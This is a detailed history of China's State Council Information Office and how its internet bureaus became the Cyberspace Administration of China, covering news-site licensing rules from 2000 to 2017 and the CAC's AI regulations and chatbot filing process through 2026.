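# The State Council Information Office and the Origins of China's Internet Regulator

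## How a propaganda office came to police online news, 1991–2010

The State Council Information Office (SCIO) is the name Chinese Communist Party propaganda officials use when they give government press conferences and publish white papers, which are official statements of policy and achievements with no legal force. The name suggests an ordinary press office of the State Council, China's cabinet. From 2000, SCIO staff also decided which websites in China could publish news and told those sites what to take down. The bureaus that did this work became a separate office in 2011 and then, in 2014, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator whose rules now also cover artificial intelligence.

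### One office, two names

Many Chinese institutions have a single staff and two official names, one from the Party and one from the state. Officials call this arrangement "one institution, two nameplates". The China Media Project, a research group, quotes the definition used by the commission in charge of such matters, under which an institution has one legal representative, one leadership, one body of staff and resources, and a second name "used externally according to the needs of its work". State media discuss the practice openly. It lets officials appear as civil servants before audiences who would be wary of a Party organ.

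After the army crushed the pro-democracy protests in Beijing in June 1989, foreign governments imposed sanctions on China. The Party leadership revived its External Propaganda Small Group in 1990 and in January 1991 gave it a government name, the State Council Information Office (SCIO). Its role, as quoted in Bandurski's *Ministry of Truth 真理部*, was to "explain China to foreign countries". In 1993 the Party formalised this arrangement by making the group a standing organ under its Central Committee, called the Office of External Propaganda. The same people worked under both names until 2014.

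According to Sinopsis' *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*, which traces the Office of External Propaganda through Chinese official records and officials' careers, the Central Propaganda Department, the Party's main propaganda organ, led the office but did not absorb it until 2014. The China Media Project overstates the connection by treating SCIO as simply that department under another name. The department led the office through personnel. Except for a few years around the turn of the century, the head of the Office of External Propaganda was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. The exception was Zhao Qizheng, who was SCIO's director when it issued its first internet rules.

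At one point the office had nine numbered bureaus. They organised press conferences, wrote white papers, guided local information offices and oversaw foreign-language publishing through the Foreign Languages Publishing Administration and its companies. The Seventh Bureau handled Tibet and human rights, partly through a nominally independent society that it ran from 1993. According to the Wilson Center's *China's Foreign Propaganda Machine*, staff also had the job of "clarifying and refuting" stories that foreign media had reported but Chinese media could not. The Fifth Bureau was responsible for online news, and a Ninth Bureau joined it in about 2010.

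SCIO set up an Internet Propaganda Administrative Bureau in late April 2000 to take charge of "guiding and coordinating" the news on Chinese websites, according to Kalathil's *The 'C' Word* (2000), which cites the newspaper *China Information News*. This contemporary report is the best evidence for when SCIO's internet work got its own bureau. Bandurski dates the start of SCIO's role in internet policy to the late 1990s but names no bureau. The two accounts are consistent if officials did the work for a year or two before the bureau was created. The new bureau was probably the Fifth Bureau, which Sinopsis says Qian Xiaoqian headed in the early 2000s, but only the dates support this match.

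It is less clear why an external propaganda office got this job. Bandurski reads it as a sign that the leadership saw the internet as "something foreign and external". That is plausible for the 1990s, when the leadership worried about foreign news and exile politics reaching China online. But it explains the choice of office better than the new bureau's work, which from the first day concerned what Chinese websites published for Chinese readers.

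### The first rules

Legal powers followed within months. The State Council's *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), general measures on internet information services dated 25 September, required a licence for websites that charged money and a simple filing for those that did not. Where existing rules called for it, anyone who wanted to run a site about news, publishing, education, health care or medicines first had to get consent from the authority supervising that field, which for news was SCIO.

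On 6 November SCIO and the Ministry of Information Industry, which ran telecoms, issued provisional rules for news websites. According to the China Justice Observer's summary, the rules allowed only sites belonging to official news organisations to publish news, and only with approval. Other sites, in practice commercial portals such as Sina and Sohu, could republish those organisations' news with approval, but could not do their own reporting or take news from elsewhere. CNNIC's *The Internet Timeline of China 1986~2003* (2012) records that the first permits went out on 12 December to the websites of the *People's Daily*, the Xinhua news agency, state television and a few others. One of these sites, china.com.cn, belongs to the Foreign Languages Publishing Administration, so SCIO was in effect licensing a publisher that it also supervised.

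Few people in the online news business seem to have been alarmed by the new regulations. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, interviewed editors and investors in Beijing and Shanghai for *The Great FireWall* (2001). Portals already employed in-house censors, whom users called "Big Mamas", and an editor at one of the largest portals said that they had been deleting controversial posts before any rule required it. An American lawyer in Shanghai predicted that the regulations would "fade away and be forgotten" within months, but five years later SCIO replaced them with much more detailed ones.

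### The 2005 Provisions, step by step

SCIO and the Ministry of Information Industry issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Internet News Information Services* on 25 September 2005. Staff of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body that monitors human rights in China, translated the full text (CECC, 2005). Under Article 4, SCIO supervised online news nationwide, and provincial governments' information offices did so locally.

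The Provisions defined "news" as reporting and commentary on politics, economics, military and foreign affairs and other public matters, including breaking events. The Wall Street Journal contrasted this definition with the vague older wording, "news published and republished", and saw it as a threat to bloggers and to the free-ranging discussion on the portals. The Provisions also covered discussion boards on current affairs and news sent directly to the public.

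Article 5 divided news sites into three classes, which determined what each site could publish and whose permission it needed.

| Who ran the site | What it could carry | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| A news organisation, going beyond what it had already printed or broadcast | Its own new reporting, reprints, current-affairs boards | SCIO's approval |
| Anyone else, chiefly the commercial portals | Reprints from central and provincial-level news organisations, current-affairs boards; no reporting of its own | SCIO's approval |
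| A news organisation, repeating only what it had already printed or broadcast | That material | Registration with SCIO or a provincial information office, within a month of starting |

"Registration" in the last row and "filing" in the cabinet's measures of 2000 are the same Chinese word, *beian* (备案). The site's owner submitted its papers after opening and did not wait for a decision. To get approval, a portal needed 10 million yuan in registered capital, two years in business with a clean record, and at least ten full-time news editors, including five who had worked for three years at an official news organisation. Joint ventures with foreign investors could not run news sites. SCIO could still reject applicants who met these requirements, because Articles 7 and 8 also let it decide the number, type and location of news sites.

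Article 16 barred the portals from posting news that they had gathered and edited themselves. They could reprint news only from central news organisations and those directly under the provinces, had to name the source, and could not distort the original. A portal with millions of readers was thus a distributor for the official press. This was a fairly efficient way to control news, because officials already supervised the newspapers that supplied it.

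The list of forbidden content in Article 19 has eleven entries. Nine of them repeat, nearly word for word, the list in the cabinet's measures of 2000:

- content that violates the basic principles of the constitution
- threats to national security, leaks of state secrets, subversion
- harm to the nation's honour or interests
- incitement of ethnic hatred
- attacks on religious policy, and the spreading of "evil cults" or superstition
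- rumours that disturb social order
- obscenity, gambling, violence and terror
- insult and defamation
- anything else that laws or regulations prohibit

SCIO and the ministry added two more prohibitions in 2005: incitement to illegal assemblies or demonstrations, and activity in the name of an illegal civil organisation. Both concern offline organising, which the older list had covered only under its general wording on social order.

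SCIO's power extended beyond the list. Article 3 obliged news sites to "persist in correctly guiding public opinion", and SCIO could also order deletion and impose penalties for breaches of that duty. Officials could therefore order the removal of an accurate report that fell under none of the eleven headings if they thought it led readers the wrong way.

### What happened to a portal that refused

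In a hypothetical case, a licensed commercial portal posts a report about a demonstration, and SCIO officials judge that it disturbs social order. Under Article 20, the portal's own staff should have stopped it. SCIO notifies the portal under Article 23, and the portal must delete the report at once, keep a record of it and produce the record if the authorities ask. Even if the portal complies, having posted the report is enough for a warning and a possible fine under Article 27.

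If the portal refuses, SCIO warns it and may fine it 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, the same range that Article 26 sets for running a news site without permission. If the portal's own staff wrote the report, Article 28 adds a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan for breaking the ban on original reporting. These fines are small. The Wall Street Journal put the top fine at about $3,700, and 30,000 yuan is 0.3% of the capital that a portal needed to apply for approval.

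The most serious penalty, listed last, applies when the circumstances are "severe", a word the Provisions leave undefined. SCIO issues a written determination, and the telecoms regulator then shuts down the service or orders the company that connects it to the internet to cut it off. On paper the regulator has no choice, since the text reads "shall". But SCIO officials, who judged the content, relied on another ministry to disconnect anyone. Licensing was split in the same way, because a site with SCIO's approval still had to complete the telecoms regulator's own procedures under Article 13.

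### Orders outside the published rules

Bandurski writes that by the 2000s SCIO was the most active of the bodies controlling the internet, and that its internet office regularly sent news sites directives about sensitive subjects. Chinese users began calling the whole apparatus the "Ministry of Truth", after Orwell. The directives seem to have drawn on the same sources of guidance used to control newspapers. Global Voices relayed a Chinese blog's membership list for the Central Propaganda Department's "critical reading group", which included Liu Zhengrong, then deputy director of SCIO's internet bureau, as well as an SCIO deputy director and an inspector from the Ministry of Information Industry.

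CECC's *China Requires Real Names, Identification Numbers To Post Comments Online* (2009) summarises a *New York Times* report that SCIO secretly ordered news sites in late July 2009 to require a real name and identity card number from new users who wanted to comment. Editors at two major portals told the newspaper that the big sites and scores of others had complied by early August. The requirement did not apply to existing users, blog hosts, forums or the government's own news sites. The commission's staff could not find the directive online, but found that Sohu, Netease and MSN appeared to be following it.

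The secrecy extended to the press. The Hong Kong newspaper *Ta Kung Pao* broke the story but removed it from its website days later. Editors at a mainland paper dropped their follow-up after being warned that the order was a state secret. SCIO reportedly denied that any "real name system" existed but acknowledged that users had to register before commenting. That denial is hard to reconcile with what the commission saw on the portals, although the only evidence for the directive itself is the editors' account.

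Earlier public attempts to require real-name registration had met opposition. In 2007 internet companies resisted a plan to register all bloggers by name, and the government backed away. In the spring of 2009 the city of Hangzhou published a real-name regulation, then reportedly shelved it; 78% of respondents in a large online poll had opposed the rule. SCIO instead gave a private instruction to a few dozen companies that depended on it for permission to carry news, so the public could not object until the requirement was already in force. This was probably why SCIO chose secrecy, though that is an inference.

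### Too many regulators

SCIO had a great deal of leverage over licensed portals but much less over the internet as a whole. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported in 2000 that SCIO handled content, the Ministry of Information Industry handled service and access, and the Ministry of State Security watched users. The results were erratic, especially in the blocking of foreign sites. The *New York Times* site was blocked during the committee's visit, but its articles on China were readable on the *International Herald Tribune* site. Guo Liang, an internet specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the committee that people often asked who decided what to block, and that "nobody knows".

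Other agencies also began to regulate the internet. CNNIC, which manages China's domain names, lists internet rules issued by the Ministry of Public Security in 1997, the State Secrets Bureau in 2000 and the State Drug Administration in 2001, as well as a joint measure on internet cafés issued by four agencies in 2001. Some of the agencies' claims to authority overlapped. In November 2000, the Ministry of Information Industry issued its own rules for bulletin boards on the same day that it and SCIO jointly issued the news rules. In 2005, SCIO took charge of the bulletin boards that dealt with current affairs.

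The State Council had a coordinating committee. DigiChina's *State Council General Office Notice Concerning Establishing a Leading Group*, a translation of the order that created one such group around the turn of the century, lists senior officials from the ministries of public security, state security, information industry and finance, from the broadcasting and secrecy authorities, and from the army's general staff. SCIO and the Central Propaganda Department each had one seat. But the practical work went to the Ministry of Information Industry, which was a party to the disputes that the group might have settled.

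Ten years on, SCIO responded by expanding. A *New York Times* extract on China Digital Times describes an "Internet news coordination bureau" that SCIO had launched without announcement to oversee social networking sites. The bureau's head had been meeting foreign diplomats for weeks before SCIO admitted that it existed, by editing a page on its website the day after the newspaper sent a question. This was very probably the Ninth Bureau, since Sinopsis identifies the Fifth and Ninth Bureaus as SCIO's internet arm by 2011. People who knew of the plans told the newspaper that regulators were "jostling" for the power and prestige that now came with the internet. The new bureau did not end this competition. In the spring of 2011, BIIA's *China Announces New Internet Agency* still referred to "the dozen or more" ministries and agencies with an interest in the field, and Farahmand (2011), in *China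 Launches Agency to Oversee Internet Control*, named the telecoms and police ministries among those running it.

### The censor as spokesman

On 8 June 2010 SCIO published a white paper on the internet in China. The office was now both ordering portals to delete reports and, in its original role, explaining to foreigners why the system was a good one. SCIO stated that the government "guarantees citizens' freedom of speech on the Internet" and that its way of regulating was "consistent with international practices".

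SCIO based its argument largely on the volume of online activity. According to CECC's *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010), the office cited 220 million bloggers, more than three million posts a day, official websites where citizens could report corruption, and a plan to raise internet access from 28.9% to 45% of the population in five years. The commission accepted that the internet's growth had given people more room to speak, but objected that the number of posts does not show what people are allowed to post. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, permits restrictions on speech for purposes such as national security and public order. In the commission's view, Chinese authorities and companies routinely went further and removed political criticism.

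SCIO also maintained that Chinese law "clearly" prohibited harmful content, such as content that subverts state power, undermines national unity or infringes on national honour and interests. These categories come from Article 19, which SCIO had issued five years earlier without defining its terms. In February 2010, four months before the white paper, people including a Chinese web developer and a Chinese scholar of internet politics told the *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the *People's Daily*, that there were no clear guidelines on what people could publish.

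## From a bureau to a Party-led regulator, 2011–2018

### A new name for the same staff

On 4 May 2011 the General Office of the State Council announced a new body, the State Internet Information Office. Little changed at first except the name. The office worked from SCIO's building under an extra nameplate, according to Chinascope's *China Establishes the National Internet Network Information Office*, a summary of the Chinese notice. SCIO's existing internet regulators staffed the office and still reported to SCIO.

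SCIO's director, Wang Chen, became director of the new office as well. China Daily's *China sets up State Internet information office* (2011) names three deputies. Qian Xiaoqian, who had once run the Fifth Bureau, came from SCIO. The other two were serving vice-ministers, one from the Ministry of Public Security and one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which had taken over telecoms from the Ministry of Information Industry. The office's announced duties were to:

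- direct, coordinate and supervise the management of online content
- approve businesses that reported news online
- guide the development of online games, video and publishing
- build up major news websites and manage the government's online propaganda
- investigate and punish websites that broke the law
- oversee telecoms companies' work on domain names, IP addresses, website registration and internet access

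SCIO was already doing much of this for news. Other agencies regulated games, video and telecoms, and the new office was only to guide them. This was the main reason observers doubted it would end the turf wars. The *New York Times* report *China Establishes New Internet Regulator* (2011) counted at least 14 government units with some role in online content. Bill Bishop, an internet analyst in Beijing, expected "quite a fight" before any of them gave up power over such a lucrative business. He could not tell from the announcement whether the office would oversee the other agencies or merely coordinate with them.

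*China Creates New Internet Overseer* (Chao, 2011) reported that every internet company needed a licence from MIIT. Video sites needed another from the broadcasting regulator, and games companies needed approval from both the press regulator and the Ministry of Culture. In 2009 the press regulator and the ministry had issued conflicting orders about World of Warcraft, China's most popular online game, and it went offline for five months. The new office did not take over any of these licences.

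The announcement came less than three months after anonymous online calls for protests in more than a dozen Chinese cities, inspired by the uprising in Tunisia. Farahmand and others connected the announcement to these calls. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, the government cited poor coordination among regulators, as well as online gambling, fraud and pornography. Both explanations may be true, because SCIO had been trying to expand its internet role since at least 2010.

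### Lu Wei and the microbloggers

The office slowly acquired its own leadership. Creemers (2015), in *The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance*, records that it got two full-time deputy directors in 2012, Peng Bo from SCIO's internet side and Wang Xiujun, formerly MIIT's chief engineer. It got its own director in 2013, when Lu Wei, the head of propaganda for the city of Beijing, replaced Wang Chen. Lu also became a deputy director of SCIO, so the two bodies remained linked through their leadership.

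Lu was in the post by 10 May 2013, according to Chinese news coverage from that day. Adam Segal, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *China replaces its internet czar. Will its policies change, too?*, dates the appointment to April, and Creemers dates it to the spring. Some biographies mistakenly give August, which is when Lu became prominent.

On 10 August Lu met a group of celebrities from Weibo, the microblogging service where much of China's political argument then took place. The guests included the property developer Pan Shiyi and the investor Charles Xue. According to the official account, they agreed with Lu that internet users should respect "seven bottom lines": laws and regulations, the socialist system, the national interest, citizens' lawful rights, social order, morality and factual accuracy. The list had no legal force, and several items were even vaguer than the content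 bans in SCIO's 2005 rules.

Ten days later the police began a campaign against online crime and arrested people for spreading rumours. The *Beijing Youth Daily* reported that by mid-November the authorities had dealt with at least 100,000 Weibo accounts under the seven bottom lines. In August 2014 Lu's office made the slogan indirectly binding by requiring companies that ran public accounts on messaging apps to have their users promise to respect it in the terms of service.

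Creemers later told the Associated Press that Lu had taken "a government that was scared of the internet" and put it in control. It is hard to say how much of this was Lu's doing, because the police were also arresting people at the time. Creemers also writes that the leadership favoured platforms that were more private, such as WeChat, where political talk could not spread as widely but the authorities could still watch it.

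### The break with SCIO in 2014

The office left SCIO in three steps, over six months.

On 27 February 2014 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chaired the first meeting of the Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatisation. ("Informatisation" is the official word for spreading information technology through the economy and government.) Lu's office became the group's secretariat, which gave it a second name, as a Party body, and a new superior. Creemers lists 22 members, including the premier, the head of the Central Propaganda Department, the central bank governor, the army's chief of staff and the ministers of finance and public security.

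The leading group took over the work of the cabinet's earlier coordinating groups on information technology, whose last secretariat had become part of MIIT in 2008. The CAC therefore inherited its staff and content work from SCIO, but much of its mandate over cybersecurity, infrastructure and technology policy from the cabinet groups, on which SCIO had held at most a seat.

In March the Party's Central Committee abolished the Office of External Propaganda, the Party body that used the SCIO name. Sinopsis takes this date from the Party's published history of its central organs. The Central Propaganda Department absorbed the rest of the office and began using the SCIO name. The Party did not announce any of this, and the government's website did not update its entry on SCIO until September 2017.

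Legal authority came last. In a one-sentence notice dated 26 August, the State Council put the "re-established" office in charge of managing online content nationwide, including supervision and law enforcement. The full text is in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China to Be Responsible* (2014). The office had been able to punish websites since 2011, but only as one regulator among many. Lu's office had already issued its rules for messaging apps on 7 August, 19 days before the notice.

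The CAC is the State Internet Information Office under a new English name. The August 2014 notice uses the same Chinese name as in 2011, *Guojia hulianwang xinxi bangongshi* (国家互联网信息办公室), and Lu continued to run the office. But many accounts treat the CAC as an agency founded in 2014. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2016), for example, called it "newly created" and wrote as if Lu had left the "less powerful" State Internet Information Office to run it. The committee was right that the office gained power, which came from its new superior and its new authority over content.

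Propaganda officials kept some influence over the CAC. Lu was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, so he answered to that department's head in one job and directly to Xi in the other. Creemers could not establish which reporting line mattered more. The CAC's place among the ministries was also unclear, and the CAC and the foreign ministry sent separate delegations to an international conference on cyberspace in The Hague.

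### Who left and who stayed

The field lost several of SCIO's internet officials around this time. Li Wufeng, a SCIO deputy director, had headed the Fifth Bureau and then served as a deputy director of the State Internet Information Office. He fell to his death from an office window days after the Central Committee's decision in March. In April the Party's discipline commission announced an investigation of Gao Jianyun, a deputy head of the Fifth Bureau, and in September the Party expelled him. In 2015 Peng Bo and Liu Zhengrong, both veterans of the same bureau, left the CAC for other posts.

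Sinopsis calls it "speculative" to conclude that the new leadership was unhappy with the old internet team's work, although this looks like a purge. Discipline officials had reportedly questioned Li, but nobody has shown what about. Foreign media linked Li's death to a shake-up at the China Three Gorges Corporation, where he had once held a post, but the executives removed there soon received other senior jobs. Liu's later appointment as a deputy head of Xinhua does not suggest disgrace either.

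Lu remained in office until 29 June 2016, when Chinese media reported his removal "without explanation or warning", in the words of The China Story's *Nailing Jello to a Wall*. China Daily's *New internet chief named in reshuffle* (2016) mentioned no new post for him. In March 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for taking bribes.

His successor, Xu Lin, had been propaganda chief of Shanghai, much as Lu had been in Beijing. In 2018 Xu left the CAC to head SCIO, and Zhuang Rongwen took over the CAC. By 2022 Zhuang was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. The leadership has thus continued to treat the two bodies as parts of one career path, even though neither has been the other's superior since 2014.

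### The transfer in law

SCIO's 2005 rules on online news stayed in force for three years after the break and still named SCIO as the regulator. The CAC's replacement rules took effect on 1 June 2017. Their text, in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), keeps the old definition of news almost word for word.

| | 2005 rules | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | SCIO | CAC |
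| Local regulators | Provincial governments' information offices | Local internet information offices |
| Legal basis given in Article 1 | None | The Cybersecurity Law, the cabinet's measures of 2000 and the notice of August 2014 |
| Services covered | News sites, current-affairs boards, news sent directly to the public | Websites, apps, forums, blogs, microblogs, public accounts, messaging tools, live streaming |
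| Permission | Approval or registration, depending on who ran the site and what it carried | A licence for everyone, valid for three years |
| Top fine | 30,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
| Who could halt a licensed site's news | The telecoms regulator, on SCIO's written determination | The CAC and its local offices |

The change in the last row probably matters most in practice. The CAC can suspend a site's news updates on its own authority, and the telecoms regulator acts afterwards if the site has also broken the cabinet's general measures.

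Other parts of the 2005 system survived, including the limits on reprints and the duty to guide public opinion correctly. Commercial portals still cannot do their own reporting, because only news organisations and bodies under news or propaganda departments can get a licence to gather news.

Some of the additions made SCIO's informal methods official. Article 13 turned the secret 2009 real-name order into an open requirement for everyone who uses a news platform to publish, and cited the Cybersecurity Law. Each site must have an editor-in-chief, who must be a Chinese citizen and bears overall responsibility for content. The China Media Project described this person as "a head to chop off". Article 17 requires a company to go through a security assessment with the CAC or a provincial office when it adds features that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

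### New laws and a permanent commission

Between 2016 and 2021 the national legislature gave the CAC powers that SCIO had never held. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, describes them in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 put the CAC in charge of planning and coordinating cybersecurity across agencies. This role covered standards for critical network equipment, security reviews and the transfer of important and personal data abroad. In 2021 the Data Security Law added coordination of online data security, and the Personal Information Protection Law added supervision of privacy.

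The CAC's coordinating role gives it less power than the term suggests. Horsley finds that the extent of its authority to make rules alone is unclear outside content and cross-border data. Smith and Logan, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2018, argue that under Lu the CAC struggled against better-resourced bodies, including MIIT, the police ministry and the Central Propaganda Department, and that this held back the Cybersecurity Law. They thought a dispute between the CAC and provincial officials probably explained why Facebook gained and then lost permission to open a Chinese subsidiary in July 2018.

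By then the leadership had tried to strengthen the CAC's position. On 21 March 2018 the Central Committee published a plan that turned the leading group into a permanent body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, with the CAC as its office. With the upgrade, the CAC gained more money and staff and some of MIIT's functions, according to Smith and Logan. Its Chinese name as a Party body changed to match the commission's, but its name as a state body stayed the same.

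Xi chaired the commission in 2018, but Cai Qi apparently succeeded him in early 2023, according to unnamed sources cited by the *South China Morning Post* in March 2024. Cai is Xi's chief of staff and the fifth-ranking member of the Party leadership, and he has also taken over the Central Party School (Ma, 2026). The commission is secretive, so official confirmation is hard to find. As of August 2022, Horsley had found no report of any of its meetings. Xi is still interested in internet policy, and led a Politburo study session on governing cyberspace in November 2025, according to the think tank CSIS.

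### Is the CAC a state agency?

The question matters to anyone the CAC regulates, because Chinese law lets people appeal against and sue most government agencies, but not the Party. Horsley finds evidence on both sides.

The CAC behaves like a ministry in much of its daily work. Since 2017 it has issued rules under its state name, usually after publishing a draft for 30 days of comment. It grants licences, imposes fines and meets foreign governments. The State Council also appoints its leaders, although the Party posts of those in office in 2022 had been announced first. The State Council was still making these appointments in September 2026, when, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026), it named Zhang Yongjun a deputy director of the CAC in the same announcement as several vice-ministers and a deputy director of the tobacco monopoly.

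The strongest evidence on the other side is the State Council's notice of 22 March 2018 on its own structure, in which it described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. The data laws also support this view, because they refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", where the usual wording for a government body would be "other State Council departments".

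The CAC also does not publish its budget, an annual report on open government information, or the provisions that set out its duties, structure and staffing, all of which agencies normally disclose. Yet one of its deputy directors sat on the national leading group for open government. Party status cannot fully explain these omissions, since the state secrets administration, which also has both a Party and a state name, publishes the annual report.

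Courts have not settled whether the CAC is a Party or state organ. In 2019 a court in Harbin ruled that the city's internet information office was not an administrative organ and could not be sued. A year later the Shanghai office responded to a suit over an information request and apparently did not dispute that it was a proper defendant. Horsley found no case against the national office. She concludes that the CAC is a Party organ, but accepts that this depends on whether its state side ever acts independently of its Party side, which outsiders cannot observe.

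DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange at the end of June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, stopped DiDi from registering new users and soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. DiDi may have angered officials by selling the shares after they had asked it to wait. Horsley doubts that the CAC had the authority to do this. Reviews at that time covered purchases of products and services that might endanger security, and Chinese law did not require approval for the share sale. On 10 July the CAC proposed rules to cover foreign listings by certain companies holding personal data on more than a million people.

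The review lasted more than a year, although the rules allowed 45 days, or three and a half months in contested cases. In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi $1.2 billion for violating the Cybersecurity Law and the two data laws. It acted under its state name and cited statutes, as an ordinary agency would. But the review rules give the Party's cyberspace commission the final say, and the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

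The size of the fine did not come from SCIO's old powers over news, which still carry a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan. The secrecy is more like SCIO's practice, but national security reviews are often secret, so the link to SCIO is at best a partial explanation. The CAC opened reviews of two other companies shortly after DiDi's but never announced the results. The companies issued short statements saying they had corrected unspecified security problems.

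## How the regulator applies its inherited powers to AI

The CAC's first binding rule on AI was about news feeds. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traces the rule to official alarm over Toutiao, an app that picked stories for each user based on their reading habits. Under SCIO's 2005 rules, editors at web portals still chose which official news went at the top of the page. Toutiao left that choice to an algorithm, which weakened the Party's control over what people read first. The CAC already supervised online content, so recommendation software fell within its remit. It later treated face-swapping software, chatbots and AI companions the same way.

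### Five rules in five years

Between December 2021 and April 2026 the CAC issued five binding rules on AI, each jointly with other government bodies. All five were in force in December 2026. In the table, "the three data laws" means the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and "the planning commission" means the National Development and Reform Commission.

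| Subject | Issued | In force | Issued with | Main legal basis cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | The three data laws, the cabinet's internet measures of 2000 |
| Synthetic media | November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | MIIT, police ministry | The same |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Planning commission, MIIT, ministries of education, science and police, broadcasting regulator | The three data laws, the Science and Technology Progress Law |
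| Labelling of AI-generated content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | MIIT, police ministry, broadcasting regulator | The Cybersecurity Law, the three earlier AI rules |
| Human-like AI services | April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | Planning commission, MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | The three data laws, the cabinet's regulations on minors online |

The rule on recommendation algorithms already went beyond news. According to a survey by the law firm Han Kun (2026), it bars companies from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and requires them to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The labelling rule requires a visible label on AI-generated material and a hidden one in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one of the main reasons enforcement intensified in 2026.

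The last column shows a gradual move away from SCIO's legal foundations. The synthetic-media rule names the cabinet's measures of 2000, the source of most of SCIO's list of forbidden content, but the generative AI measures do not. The CAC cited the 2000 measures again in its December 2025 draft on human-like AI, then left them out of the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese. Both texts that omit the 2000 measures also refer to "other" laws and regulations, so the omission does not exempt anyone from the older measures.

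No binding rule deals specifically with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. The CAC, the planning commission and MIIT issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the guidelines as part of a drive to spread AI through the economy. In November, according to China News Service, MIIT announced stricter control over network access for devices with agents. The same week, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary pact in which, according to Science and Technology Daily, they promise risk assessments and emergency cut-offs. A CAC rule on "digital virtual humans", such as computer-generated presenters, was still a draft in August.

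### Taking a chatbot through the process

The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that has trained its own model and uses it only internally or for research. Once the company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". A general-purpose chatbot would be hard to exclude from that description because it answers anyone's questions on any subject.

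The company applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits a form, a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its instructions to the people who labelled its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. If a company's product only calls a model that someone else has filed, the company has a simpler task and registers with the local office.

The assessment follows a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. The committee later developed it into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including inciting subversion and damaging the national image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive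 fields such as medicine.

Testing starts with the training data. The company samples each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished collection, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98% of what it checks must be acceptable.

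To test the model's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions the company tries from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that declines to discuss politics at all would fail.

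The provincial office reviews the application and runs its own tests, and the national CAC makes the final decision. The 2023 measures set no deadline for that decision and give no grounds for refusal. An employee of an AI company told the *Financial Times*, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), that the company failed at its first attempt for reasons that were not very clear. It consulted its peers, guessed at adjustments and passed months later. The process may have become easier since. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

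If the CAC accepts the filing, the company receives a number, which it must display with the model's name. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 services, and local offices had registered 955 applications built on filed models, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

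If the chatbot gives a forbidden answer after approval, the company must stop the output, delete it, correct the model (for instance, by further training), and report to the authorities. Penalties come from the data laws and other existing legislation. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can warn the company and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's July newsletter.

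Companies also withdraw products before anyone orders them to. Two of the largest chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, announced that they would shut down their custom agents on 15 July 2026, the day the rule on human-like AI took effect. Many of these agents were user-created characters with personalities and long-term memories. Doubao attributed the change to a "product function adjustment". An academic quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) linked the shutdowns to the agents' personalities and memories, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

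### Old and new elements

SCIO's 2005 rules on online news are recognisable in this process, though the CAC has changed how most of their parts work.

| | News portals, 2005 | Public chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approval by SCIO | Filing with the CAC, which must accept it before launch |
| Conditions for applicants | 10 million yuan in capital, experienced news editors, no foreign joint ventures | No similar conditions; the model and its data must pass tests |
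| Permitted source material | News from official organisations | Lawfully obtained data that passes sampling |
| Responsibility for content | Distributor of other organisations' news | Producer of the chatbot's answers |
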